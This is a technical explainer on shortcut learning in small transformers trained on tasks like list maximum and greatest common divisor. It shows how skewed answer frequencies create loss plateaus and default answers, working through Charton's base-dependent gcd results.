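# Shortcut learning from skewed label distributions in small transformer models

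## The tasks, the models and the uneven answers

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model fits its training data by relying on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, rather than on what makes the answer right. The model does well on examples that resemble its training data but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right answer.

Small transformers are convenient for studying how shortcut learning happens inside a network. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The small ones have only a few layers, and researchers train them from scratch on a single task with exact answers. Some of these tasks are arithmetic, such as finding the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two integers, or modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder when a power like $7^5$ is divided by a fixed number. Others are selection tasks,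 such as finding the largest or second-largest item in a list. Researchers can generate as many examples as they like, check every answer, and often calculate beforehand how frequently each answer will come up. Some answers tend to come up much more often than others. When a few answers cover most of the examples, a model can score well by combining some easy features with the most common answer, without computing the function.

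### One list through a small transformer

A very simple model can find the largest item in a list, such as the 8 in 3, 8, 1, 6, 2. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public reverse-engineering puzzle, the easier of two models has a single attention layer and reaches 100% accuracy on lists of digits. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, wrote out the same computation for a model that takes ten integers. The steps below follow their equations.

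A token is an item from the model's fixed vocabulary, here one of the ten digits. For each token the model looks up a vector, a row of $d$ numbers, in an embedding matrix $E$. It then adds a second vector, from a matrix $P$, that marks the token's place in the list. With $x$ standing for the five tokens, this gives

$$h^{(0)} = xE + P.$$

These vectors, one per position, are the start of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

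Attention heads move information between positions. The model in this example gives its answer at the last position, the one holding the 2, so the head has to bring information about the 8 over to that position. It does so with four learned matrices, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$:

$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h^{(0)}QK^{T}h^{(0)T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)h^{(0)}VO + h^{(0)}.$$

The fraction in brackets gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A mask stops each position from attending to later ones, but the last position can still attend to the whole list.

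The QK circuit, the part of the head built from $Q$ and $K$, determines which tokens the head attends to. If we ignore position, it is a ten-by-ten table with a score for each pair of attending and attended digits. The OV circuit, built from $V$ and $O$, determines what an attended token adds to the output. It is also a ten-by-ten table, which shows how much each attended digit adds to the logit of each possible answer. A logit is an answer's score before the model turns scores into probabilities.

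Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the QK and OV circuits can be interpreted separately. They imagine running an attention-only model once, saving its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In a one-layer model, the saved weights depend only on the QK circuit. With the weights frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so an attended token's effect depends only on its attention weight and its row in the OV table.

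In the trained models, Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rose by 1.236 on average with each step up in the attended number, so a number received about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. In the example list, the 8 would therefore receive 92% of the attention, the 6 would receive 7.8%, and the other three digits would share about 0.3%. The OV circuit mostly copied the attended token, raising that token's logit by about 21.7 more than it raised the average other logit. In the example, this would put the logit of 8 roughly 18 above the logit of 6, which is a very safe margin.

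Most transformers have a multilayer perceptron (MLP) after each attention layer, which processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by that number. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons in large language models that respond to recognisable numerical patterns. One is highly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

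At the end, an unembedding matrix $U$ converts the last position's vector into one logit for each possible answer, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss over all examples. The loss for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. An answer that is correct in 41% of the examples supplies 41% of the terms in the average.

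### Even inputs, uneven answers

Let each of five digits take every value from 0 to 9 with equal probability, independently of the others. All $10^5$ lists are then equally likely. The largest digit is at most $m$ in exactly $(m+1)^5$ of them. Subtracting the $m^5$ lists whose largest digit is smaller than $m$ leaves

$$P(\max = m) = \frac{(m+1)^5 - m^5}{10^5}.$$

Although the inputs are distributed as evenly as possible, the correct answer is 9 for 41.0% of them and 8 for 26.3%. It is 0 for only one list in 100,000, the one with five zeros.

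The gcd is skewed towards small answers. Two random integers are both multiples of $k$ with probability $1/k^2$. Their gcd is exactly $k$ if, after division by $k$, the two quotients have no common factor left, which happens with probability $6/\pi^2$. Hence

$$P(\gcd = k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

a law that Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, credits to Cesàro. Strictly it holds in the limit of an unbounded range, but for integers up to a million, the range Charton used, the difference is negligible.

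| Correct answer | Largest of five digits | gcd of two integers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | does not occur |
| 1 | 0.03% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 26.3% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 41.0% | 0.8% |

The possible gcds extend far beyond those in the table. Charton generated training data in blocks of 300,000 pairs. By this law, a gcd of 100 occurs about 18 times in such a block, compared with about 182,000 times for a gcd of 1.

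Each column is a label prior, which is how often each answer is correct in the training data, ignoring the input. Labels are skewed when some answers are much more common than others. The amount of skew depends on details of the set-up that can look harmless. If the five digits have to be different from one another, as the integers are in Wu's version of the task, 9 is correct half the time and 0 to 3 are never correct. Asking for the second-largest digit (with repeats allowed, so that the answer for 9, 9, 4, 1, 0 is 9) makes the distribution much flatter, and the most common answer is then 7, at 20.9%.

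The label distribution also depends on whether the task asks for a value or a position. In the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, one family of models outputs the position of the second-largest number in a random sequence. When the numbers are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every position is equally likely to hold the second-largest, so the label prior is uniform. These models are recurrent networks, but the same point about labels applies to transformers.

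### When the labels are balanced and a shortcut still works

A task with equally common labels can still be imbalanced in how often an easy feature agrees with the correct answer. Sum parity, the task of deciding whether the sum of a list is odd or even, is a good example. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) used lists of five integers from 0 to 19. Half of those values are odd, so a random list has an even sum exactly half the time.

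The shortcut was the parity of the largest number. In random lists this feature barely predicts the label, matching the parity of the sum in 50.0003% of cases. An experimenter can make it useful by choosing which lists go into the training set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 lists, 450 have an even sum and an even largest number, 450 have an odd sum and an odd largest number, and the remaining 100 are mismatched, 50 with an even sum and 50 with an odd sum. The labels are still balanced at 500 each, but a model that uses only the largest number gets 90% of the examples right, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the input.

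In the task of finding the largest of five digits, by contrast, a model can score 41% by always answering 9, without using any feature of the input. The two imbalances also need different remedies. Making every answer equally common would change the digit task substantially but leave the 1,000 parity lists unchanged, because their answers are already equally common.

Skewing how often the shortcut agrees with the label can also skew the labels themselves. The largest of five random integers from 0 to 19 is odd 56% of the time, chiefly because 19 is the most likely maximum. Filtering random lists until 90% agree with the shortcut, with no other precaution, would give 55% of the training set an odd sum. An experiment about agreement with a shortcut therefore has to control the balance of labels separately.

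### Heuristics, algorithms and held-out accuracy

A heuristic here is a rule that succeeds only because of how the training inputs are distributed, while an algorithm is a rule that gives the correct answer for every valid input in a stated domain. A model could also memorise individual questions with their answers, but memorisation can explain little of the accuracy on a task like Charton's, where there are $10^{12}$ possible pairs and few of them recur. A model may combine many heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that large language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose small contributions add up to the right answer.

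A rule can give the largest of five digits on 92.2% of random lists without ever comparing two digits. It checks for a 9, then an 8, then a 7, answers with the first one it finds, and otherwise answers 6. If the checks extend down to 4, with 3 as the fallback, the rule is right on 99.8% of lists. If they extend down to 2, with 1 as the fallback, it is wrong only on the list of five zeros. A test on 10,000 random lists would miss that list about nine times in ten, and the rule would then score 100%.

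The usual safeguard in machine learning is to measure accuracy on held-out data, examples kept out of training. This detects memorisation but is a poor way to detect a heuristic, because held-out examples from the same distribution have the same common answers and the same agreement between features and answers as the training set. If two rules disagree only on inputs with total probability $\varepsilon$, their accuracies differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and a test on $n$ examples contains no such input with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Wu's method estimates accuracy separately for each correct answer $v$, multiplies each estimate by $P(\max = v)$ and adds the results, so rare answers have little effect on the total. In Charton's experiments, one model scored 61.3% on naturally distributed pairs while getting only one gcd under 100 right.

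Trained networks can likewise reach the same accuracy with different solutions. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, typically of 16 different integers, varying only the random starting weights. All of the models reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly while others dropped to about zero accuracy, which showed that the networks had learned two different solutions. The models that did not need the second layer failed on lists made of consecutive integers. Random lists of the training length are almost never made of consecutive integers, so testing accuracy on fresh random lists did not reveal this failure.

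Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a larger failure in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 nodes to predict which pairs of nodes a path connects. The models got every pair right on almost all held-out random networks, but on almost none of the networks made of two separate ten-node chains. Ye and colleagues trace this to a heuristic that treats two nodes as connected when both have many links, which works on typical random networks. The correct algorithm multiplies the table of direct links by itself to find longer and longer paths. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure, at least for the simplified transformer that they analysed mathematically. With $L$ layers, that transformer can be exact whenever the longest shortest path is at most $3^L$ steps. Two layers can therefore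 handle nine steps, which is the length of each chain.

The $3^L$ limit is also a reason to keep the words "in a stated domain". A two-layer model of this kind could be exact on every network within nine steps and unreliable beyond that, so whether its rule counts as an algorithm depends on which networks the claim covers. The largest-number models of Gross and colleagues have a similar limit. Their OV circuits copy reliably only for numbers above about 6.6 on average, so the explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is unsupported for the one to two lists in ten thousand in which all four numbers are small.

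When inputs outside the exact region are common, a model gives them a default answer, which is what it outputs when it has not distinguished an input from others with different correct answers. For example, Charton's base-10 model is exact on pairs whose gcd is 20 but outputs 1 for pairs whose gcd is 3, 7 or 9.

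## Why answer frequencies are learned first

A default answer can cover a small group of inputs or all of them. The broadest default ignores the input and gives each answer a probability equal to the fraction of examples where it is correct. A network can learn this before anything else about its task because of what happens in the first few updates of training.

### The first updates favour common answers

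Suppose the model adds a learned number $b_j$, the output bias, to the logit $z_j$ of each answer $j$, whatever the input. On an example whose correct answer is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\ln q_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where $q_y$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. Raising $b_j$ raises $z_j$ by the same amount. The second term then grows at the rate $q_j$, while the first term falls at the rate 1 if $j$ is the correct answer and doesn't change otherwise. Averaging over the training examples gives

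$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = \bar q_j - p_j,$$

the average predicted frequency of answer $j$ minus its actual frequency. Gradient descent moves a parameter against its gradient, so the bias rises for answers that the model predicts too rarely and falls for answers that it predicts too often.

An untrained model typically gives all answers roughly equal probability. In the task of finding the largest of five digits, the gradient for the output bias is therefore $0.100 - 0.410 = -0.310$ for the answer 9, $-0.163$ for 8 and $-0.060$ for 7. Training raises those three biases and lowers the other seven. If every digit were the correct answer equally often, all ten gradients would be zero. These changes don't require an attention pattern or any feature of the input.

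### The entropy plateau

If a model makes the same prediction $q$ for every input, its average loss is

$$-\sum_j p_j\ln q_j = \underbrace{-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j}_{\text{entropy of the label prior}} + \sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The best prediction that ignores the input, or optimal constant solution, is therefore the label prior, and its loss is the prior's entropy. For the largest of five digits, the loss starts near $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) and falls to 1.50 once the model has learned only the prior. A model that always gave 9 a probability of 99% and split the rest evenly among the other digits would do much worse, with a loss of 4.02.

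| Task | Loss with uniform predictions | Loss with the prior only | Accuracy with the prior only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of five digits | 2.30 | 1.50 | 41.0% |
| Largest of five different digits | 2.30 | 1.24 | 50.0% |
| Second-largest of five digits | 2.30 | 1.96 | 20.9% |
| Parity of a sum, balanced labels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50.0% |

Because these values depend only on the label prior, an experimenter can calculate them before training and mark them as horizontal lines on the loss curve. In the digit task, a flat stretch at 1.50 suggests that the model has learned only the answer frequencies. It should then predict 9 for nearly every list, with about 41% accuracy, and its predicted probabilities should barely change from one list to another. Checking individual lists is necessary because the average prediction also matches the prior when a model solves the task perfectly.

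A loss clearly below 1.50 on a large set of fresh lists means the model is using the input. For example, a model that detected a 9 and otherwise predicted the remaining answers according to their frequencies would have a loss of 0.83 and an accuracy of 67%.

### Linear networks, image classifiers and people

The bias gradient shows which way the first updates push, but not that the prior will be learned before everything else. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved a result of that kind for linear networks, which multiply the input by two weight matrices with no non-linear step in between. When the weights start small, such a network learns a set of separate modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The strength of a mode at time $t$ is

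$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the input and output patterns are correlated, $d$ is the strength of the input pattern alone, $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The curve stays near zero, then climbs steeply to $s/d$. It climbs earlier when $s$ is larger. A bias term works like an extra input that always equals 1, so it strengthens the mode that all examples share. The theorem is that this shared mode, which pushes every output towards the average label, has the largest $s$.

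The proof assumes squared-error loss rather than cross-entropy, and full-dataset gradient descent with very small steps. It also requires the data to have a constant mode, meaning every example has the same total similarity to all the examples, in both inputs and labels. Skewed labels break this condition when each input has one correct answer. Among the 100,000 digit lists, a list whose largest digit is 9 shares its label with 40,951 lists (counting itself), while the list of five zeros shares its label with no other. Rubruck and colleagues satisfied the condition with a hierarchical task in which each input had three correct labels and some labels belonged to several inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the digit task even for a linear network, and it doesn't cover transformers.

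Their experiments cover cases that the proof does not. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, on two kinds of handwritten digit, one twice as common as the other. Early in training, the outputs moved towards the optimal constant solution under both squared error and cross-entropy. With cross-entropy they started fairly close to it, which is unsurprising because a two-to-one prior has an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of an even one. The outputs also moved this way early in training on photographs of faces, where some attributes are naturally much more common than others.

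Ten people also learned the hierarchical task over three days, with pictures of planets as inputs and pictures of plants as labels. Early on, they became worse at rejecting the most widely shared labels when those labels were wrong, as one would expect if they were choosing common labels too freely. Another 46 people, recruited online, showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without this dip, so the dip isn't inevitable. Rubruck and colleagues did not establish what causes it in people.

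The results without bias terms are more relevant to transformers. Linear networks with uncorrelated inputs no longer passed through the optimal constant solution, but convolutional networks trained on ordinary digit images still did. They stopped doing so when the researchers placed each class of image in its own part of a larger picture, so that different classes shared no pixels. Ordinary images overlap a great deal, and what they have in common can act as a bias term.

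### Where a transformer can store the prior

Many transformers have no output bias. Their logits are $hU$, where $h$ is the final vector at the answer position and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. However, the average of $h$ over all inputs, $\bar h$, contributes the same amount $\bar hU$ to the logits every time. Several parts of the model can supply this constant:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the unembedding, usually ends by adding a learned bias vector.
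- The embedding of the last position is present for every input, as is the embedding of the last token if that token is always the same, such as an equals sign.
- An MLP can have its own output bias, and some of its neurons may be active on every input.
- Attention weights add up to one, so anything that all the attended tokens contribute in common passes through at full strength. More generally, the average output of an attention head is a constant.

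A short calculation shows why the prior can be learned early by this route too. While the model still makes the same prediction $q$ for every input, the average gradient on the unembedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \bar h^{T}(q-p) - \mathrm{Cov}(h,y),$$

where the covariance measures how the entries of $h$ vary with the correct answer. The first term contains the same error, $q-p$, as the gradient on an output bias. If the final vectors for different inputs point in roughly the same direction, one update moves all of their predictions towards the prior.

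The covariance term depends on the task. In an untrained model, attention is spread fairly evenly, so $h$ mostly contains information about the items one at a time. When the task is to find the largest of five digits, a single digit is informative. If it is a 9, the answer must be 9, and if it is a 0, the chance that the answer is 9 falls to 34%. A model can therefore start to use the digits soon after it starts to learn the prior, and the plateau at 1.50 may appear only as a bend in the loss curve. For a sum modulo $n$ of uniformly drawn numbers, a single number gives no information about the answer, so the covariance from this source is zero.

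Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, trained transformers to translate and found that early in training their predictions closely matched the overall frequencies of words, whatever the context. The models' output bias barely changed during training when it started at zero, so they must have stored the frequencies elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found one such place in the language models BERT and GPT-2, a bias in the last block that raised the probabilities of common words and lowered those of rare ones.

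The output bias stays idle even though the gradient derived above is not zero, probably because the model learns the answer frequencies faster through the unembedding matrix $U$. After normalisation, the 128 entries of $h$ are typically about 1 in size, so a step of plain gradient descent on $U$ can shift a logit up to 128 times as far as the same step on the bias. In the linear networks of Rubruck and colleagues, by contrast, small initial weights keep the hidden vector small, and an output bias learns faster than the weights. Separate tests on the trained model are needed to measure how much of the prior each component holds.

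### Plateaus that have nothing to do with skewed labels

Small transformers often get stuck early in training even when there is almost no skew to learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), a one-layer transformer read 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The correct sum is 0 in 6.25% of cases and each other value in 5.86%, so learning the answer frequencies barely helps. Training still stalled. The model soon learned to copy the first number, but it mostly repeated a single token at the remaining positions. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and the hidden vectors at different output positions had become nearly parallel.

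Repeated outputs are weaker evidence than they seem that the model's predictions ignore the input. Gopalani and Hu took the token with the highest logit at each position, so a tiny preference for one token, shared by all positions, is enough to produce a long run of it. They also compared positions within a sequence, whereas learning the prior means giving the same prediction for different inputs.

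The delay came mainly from attention. Multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. Starting with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained model removed the plateau almost completely, while starting with a trained MLP did not. A model can learn the prior without an attention pattern, but it needs one to find which two numbers to add. A flat loss curve therefore shows that a model has fallen back on the answer frequencies only if the loss flattens at the entropy of the label prior.

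In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, Hoover and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on a mixture of maximum, median and sum modulo 26. The models learned the maximum first, closely followed by the median and then the sum, while models trained on the sum alone had long plateaus. When the numbers are drawn uniformly, the labels are skewed for the maximum but balanced for the modular sum, so this order is consistent with skewed label frequencies helping the models learn the maximum early. But the maximum is also the easier function, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

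The length of a plateau also depends on the training method. Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that a one-layer transformer learned much faster with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, than with plain stochastic gradient descent. So a plateau that lasts ten times longer in one experiment than in another doesn't by itself mean that the task is harder.

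### Easy correlations come next

Once a model has learned the prior, it can improve only by using the input. To study what models learn next, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers from 0 to 999 and tracked the errors in each digit of the answer. People work from the units upwards, because each column's carry affects the column to its left. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, even when they had to write the units digit first.

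Zhao and colleagues explain this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of a single input number gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, because larger numbers make larger sums. No single input digit gives any information about the lower digits of the sum, but input and sum digits in the same column become correlated once the column's carry is known. For example, if the units column produces no carry, the units digit of the sum must be at least as large as the units digit of each number. During training, the loss dropped sharply as the model's predictions began to show these correlations, one digit after another.

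That coincidence could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, with error rates near the 90% of random guessing. The result was the same when they kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss, so noise in the random labels alone does not explain the failure. Randomising the units digit did not prevent the model from learning the higher digits.

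The dependence is sometimes weaker. When the model wrote its answers in the usual order and the hundreds digit was randomised, it still learned the tens and units digits, but took about five times as long. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, models learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. This fits the idea that models learn easy correlations first, since the units digit of such a product depends on only two input digits.

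In this experiment, the label prior and the easy correlation both favour the thousands digit. That digit of the sum is 1 or 2 about 46% of the time each, and 0 or 3 about 4% each, while the other three digits are exactly uniform. A model that had learned only the priors would have a loss of about 0.98 nats on the thousands digit and 2.30 on each of the others. The skew can explain the early drop in loss on the thousands digit, but not the order in which the model learns the hundreds, tens and units, because those digits are all uniform.

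### Rare answers come last

An answer contributes to the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. When a model of the digit task has learned only the prior, lists whose answer is 9 account for 24% of its loss, while lists whose answer is 3 or less together account for 3.6%. A batch of 256 random lists contains on average fewer than three of these low-answer lists, and the list of five zeros appears about once in 390 batches. Under plain gradient descent, updates that would improve these answers are therefore small or infrequent. Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps for parameters that usually have small gradients, but it can't add examples missing from a batch.

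Learning the prior also raises the loss on rare answers at first. The loss rises for every list whose largest digit is 6 or less, which is 17% of lists. When the largest digit is 3, for example, the loss is 2.30 under uniform predictions and 4.85 under the prior. Rubruck and colleagues point out that this early phase can temporarily put minority classes at a disadvantage. The phase may not do lasting harm, though. When Meister and colleagues penalised their translation models for matching the word frequencies early in training, the finished models were no better, and some were worse.

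As a model learns the common answers, the rare ones make up more of the remaining loss, but by then that loss is very small. A model that is perfect on answers from 4 to 9, and has learned only the relative frequencies of 0 to 3, has a loss of 0.007 nats. On a graph that starts at 2.30, its training would look finished. The models of Gross and colleagues copy small numbers unreliably, which is consistent with this explanation.

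The same arithmetic applies to rare kinds of input. Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999, and it reached perfect accuracy on such lists. On lists with a one-digit, a two-digit, a three-digit and a four-digit number, its accuracy stayed below 10% throughout training. Only about one in 57,000 random lists has this mix of lengths. When all four numbers shared their first three digits, so that only the last digit determined their order, accuracy stalled at around 70%.

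## Sorting inputs into groups and guessing the commonest answer: the greatest common divisor

A model can do better than guessing from overall answer frequencies by sorting inputs into groups and giving each group its most common answer. Models trained on the greatest common divisor (gcd) do this in an unusually orderly way. In the gcd study, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, Charton found that a few rules predict nearly every answer these models give, right or wrong.

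### Two test sets, two very different scores

Charton trained four-layer transformers to read two integers as strings of digits and write their gcd in the same form. Charton mainly varied the number base. In base 10, the numbers 160 and 120 take three digits each, and their gcd, 40, takes two. In base 30, where 160 is $5\times30+10$, all three numbers take two digits.

The models received new random pairs throughout training. After each epoch of 300,000 examples, Charton tested them on two sets of 100,000 pairs. The natural test set contained random pairs with the skew left in. The stratified test set contained about 1,000 pairs for each gcd from 1 to 100. To make a pair with gcd $k$, Charton drew two integers up to $10^6/k$ with no common factor and multiplied both by $k$.

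| Base | Primes dividing the base | Correct gcds up to 100 | Accuracy on natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.7% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 61.3% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% |

A model that always answered 1 would score 60.8% on natural pairs, so the base-31 model gained almost nothing from its input. The base-420 model gets 62 of the first 100 gcds wrong but still scores very well on natural pairs, because only about 3% of those pairs have one of the 62 as their gcd. The smallest of the 62 is 11, which is the gcd of one random pair in 200.

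Making the models larger didn't help. In base 30, a one-layer model with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% on natural pairs, and a model with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers and 714 million parameters scored 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored about 61%.

### Three rules that predict the answers

Charton summarised the models' behaviour in three rules:

- Pairs with the same gcd get the same answer, in about 99.9% of cases.
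- The gcds that a model gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10 they are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
- For any other gcd, the answer is the largest correctly predicted gcd that divides it.

The base-10 model therefore answers 5 when the gcd is 15, 10 when it is 30 and 16 when it is 32.

The rules make sense because the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by factors of the base. In base 2, a model only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in binary, so they share two final zeros and the model correctly answers $2^2=4$. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, which share no final zeros, so it answers 1 instead of 7. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on the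 sum of all the digits, which is harder to learn.

### The best prediction for a group

Suppose a model sorts inputs into groups and makes the same prediction $q_c$ for every input in group $c$. Its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \sum_c P(c)\left[-\sum_y P(y\mid c)\ln q_c(y)\right].$$

Each bracket is the loss, within one group, of a model that ignores the input. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the distribution of answers in that group, $q_c(y)=P(y\mid c)$, which makes its top answer the group's most common one. With only one group, this is the optimal constant solution.

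The loss that remains is the average entropy of the answers within the groups. If the model learns a feature $S$ that splits group $c$ into smaller groups, its loss falls by

$$\Delta L = P(c)\left[H(Y\mid c)-\sum_s P(s\mid c)\,H(Y\mid c,s)\right] = P(c)\,I(Y;S\mid c),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. In words, the improvement is how often the group occurs times how much the feature reveals about the answer within it. A split can be worth little because the group is rare or because the new groups have much the same answers as the old one.

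### Base 10 worked through

Two random integers are both even a quarter of the time and both multiples of 5 one time in 25. These events are independent, so the gcd is divisible by neither 2 nor 5 for $\frac34\times\frac{24}{25}=72\%$ of pairs. These pairs form the default group, in which the last digits rule out a common factor of 2 or 5 and the model has no test for other factors. The gcd is 1 for 60.8% of all pairs, and these make up 84.4% of the default group, so 1 is clearly the best answer for the group. The next most common gcds in the group are 3, at 9.4%, and 7, at 1.7%.

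The other groups work the same way. Any gcd is a product of 2s and 5s times a number $m$ divisible by neither, and $m$ has the same distribution in every group. Among pairs whose gcd has exactly two factors of 2 and one of 5, 84.4% have a gcd of 20 and 9.4% have a gcd of 60. The smallest gcd in a group is always the most common, which is why the model answers with the largest learned divisor.

Adding up the frequencies of the gcds that the base-10 model gets right gives its expected accuracy:

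$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\frac1{64}+\frac1{256}\right)\left(1+\frac1{25}+\frac1{625}\right)=84.3\%.$$

The reported 84.7% is slightly higher, probably because it is the best of six runs, each tested on a random sample. If the model separated every power of 2 and 5, the sum would rise only to 84.4%. The same calculation gives 71.2% for base 15 and 95.0% for base 30, both close to the reported figures. In the appendix, Charton uses a different formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, and attributes the models' lower accuracy to powers they hadn't learned. With the direct sum, there is almost no shortfall to explain.

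The mechanism also implies that a base-10 model should give the answer 1 a probability of about 84% throughout the default group, even for a pair like 21 and 35, whose gcd is 7. Charton reported the answers but not the probabilities, so this prediction remains untested.

### Which groups a model learns to separate

The formula for $\Delta L$ gives the value of each divisibility test. It is simple here because the gcd determines the test's result, so the information gained is the entropy of the split. If we treat each gcd as a single answer, predicting only the gcd frequencies gives a loss of 1.64 nats. The table shows how much each test reduces this loss on natural pairs.

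| Test of the gcd | Reduction in loss (nats) | Does the base-10 model learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.56 | yes |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.35 | no |
| Divisible by 5 | 0.17 | yes |
| Divisible by 4, if already by 2 | 0.14 | yes |
| Divisible by 7 | 0.10 | no |
| Divisible by 16, if already by 8 | 0.009 | yes |
| Divisible by 25, if already by 5 | 0.007 | yes |

The base-10 model learned to test for divisibility by 16 but not by 3, although the test for 3 is worth about 40 times as much. Testing for 16 is easier because it needs only the last four digits. What a model learns therefore depends on how easy a feature is to compute as well as how much it reduces the loss.

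The order in which models learned their tests reflects both how much each test is worth and how many digits it needs. The base-30 model soon predicted 17 gcds correctly, all products of 1, 2 or 4 with 1, 3 or 9 and 1 or 5. It then learned 25 at around epoch 50, 8 at around epoch 220 and 27 at around epoch 660. With each of these it also learned the products with earlier gcds, so it learned 50, 75 and 100 along with 25. The test for 8 is worth about five times as much as the test for 25, but it needs the last three base-30 digits rather than two. The test for 27 also needs three digits and is worth about an eighth as much as the test for 8.

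In large bases, models sometimes learned primes that don't divide the base. After 84 epochs, a base-1000 model correctly predicted the same 13 gcds as the base-10 model, and its loss stayed flat for about 100 more epochs. This is another kind of entropy plateau, at the entropy that remains within the groups, about 0.72 nats for these 13 gcds. Between epochs 188 and 193, the model's accuracy on pairs with gcd 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220, it correctly predicted 22 gcds, including products of 3 and the earlier ones.

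Charton relates these jumps to grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to do well on new examples. The resemblance is partial, because these models kept receiving new pairs and had little opportunity to memorise them.

### Changing the training pairs

Large gcds are rare, so an obvious remedy is to add more of them. When Charton made 5% of the training pairs have gcds spread evenly from 1 to 100, the base-30 model reached 25 correct gcds in 30 epochs instead of 250, and 27 in 175 epochs instead of 660. This sped up learning but did not raise the final number of correct gcds. The change didn't help in larger bases, and the base-1000 model ended with 15 rather than 22.

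A stronger change was to make the gcds log-uniform, so that a gcd of $k$ occurs in proportion to $1/k$ instead of $1/k^2$. Models in 9 of 35 bases then learned new primes or powers that don't divide the base. The base-211 model went from 1 correct gcd to 18, and one base-10,000 model went from 22 to 62. The base-30 model unexpectedly learned 29 and 31 rather than 7. Simple digit sums test for divisibility by 29 and 31, the numbers on either side of the base, much as adding the digits tests for divisibility by 9 in base 10. Some models did worse, including the base-4913 model, which fell from 17 correct gcds to 9.

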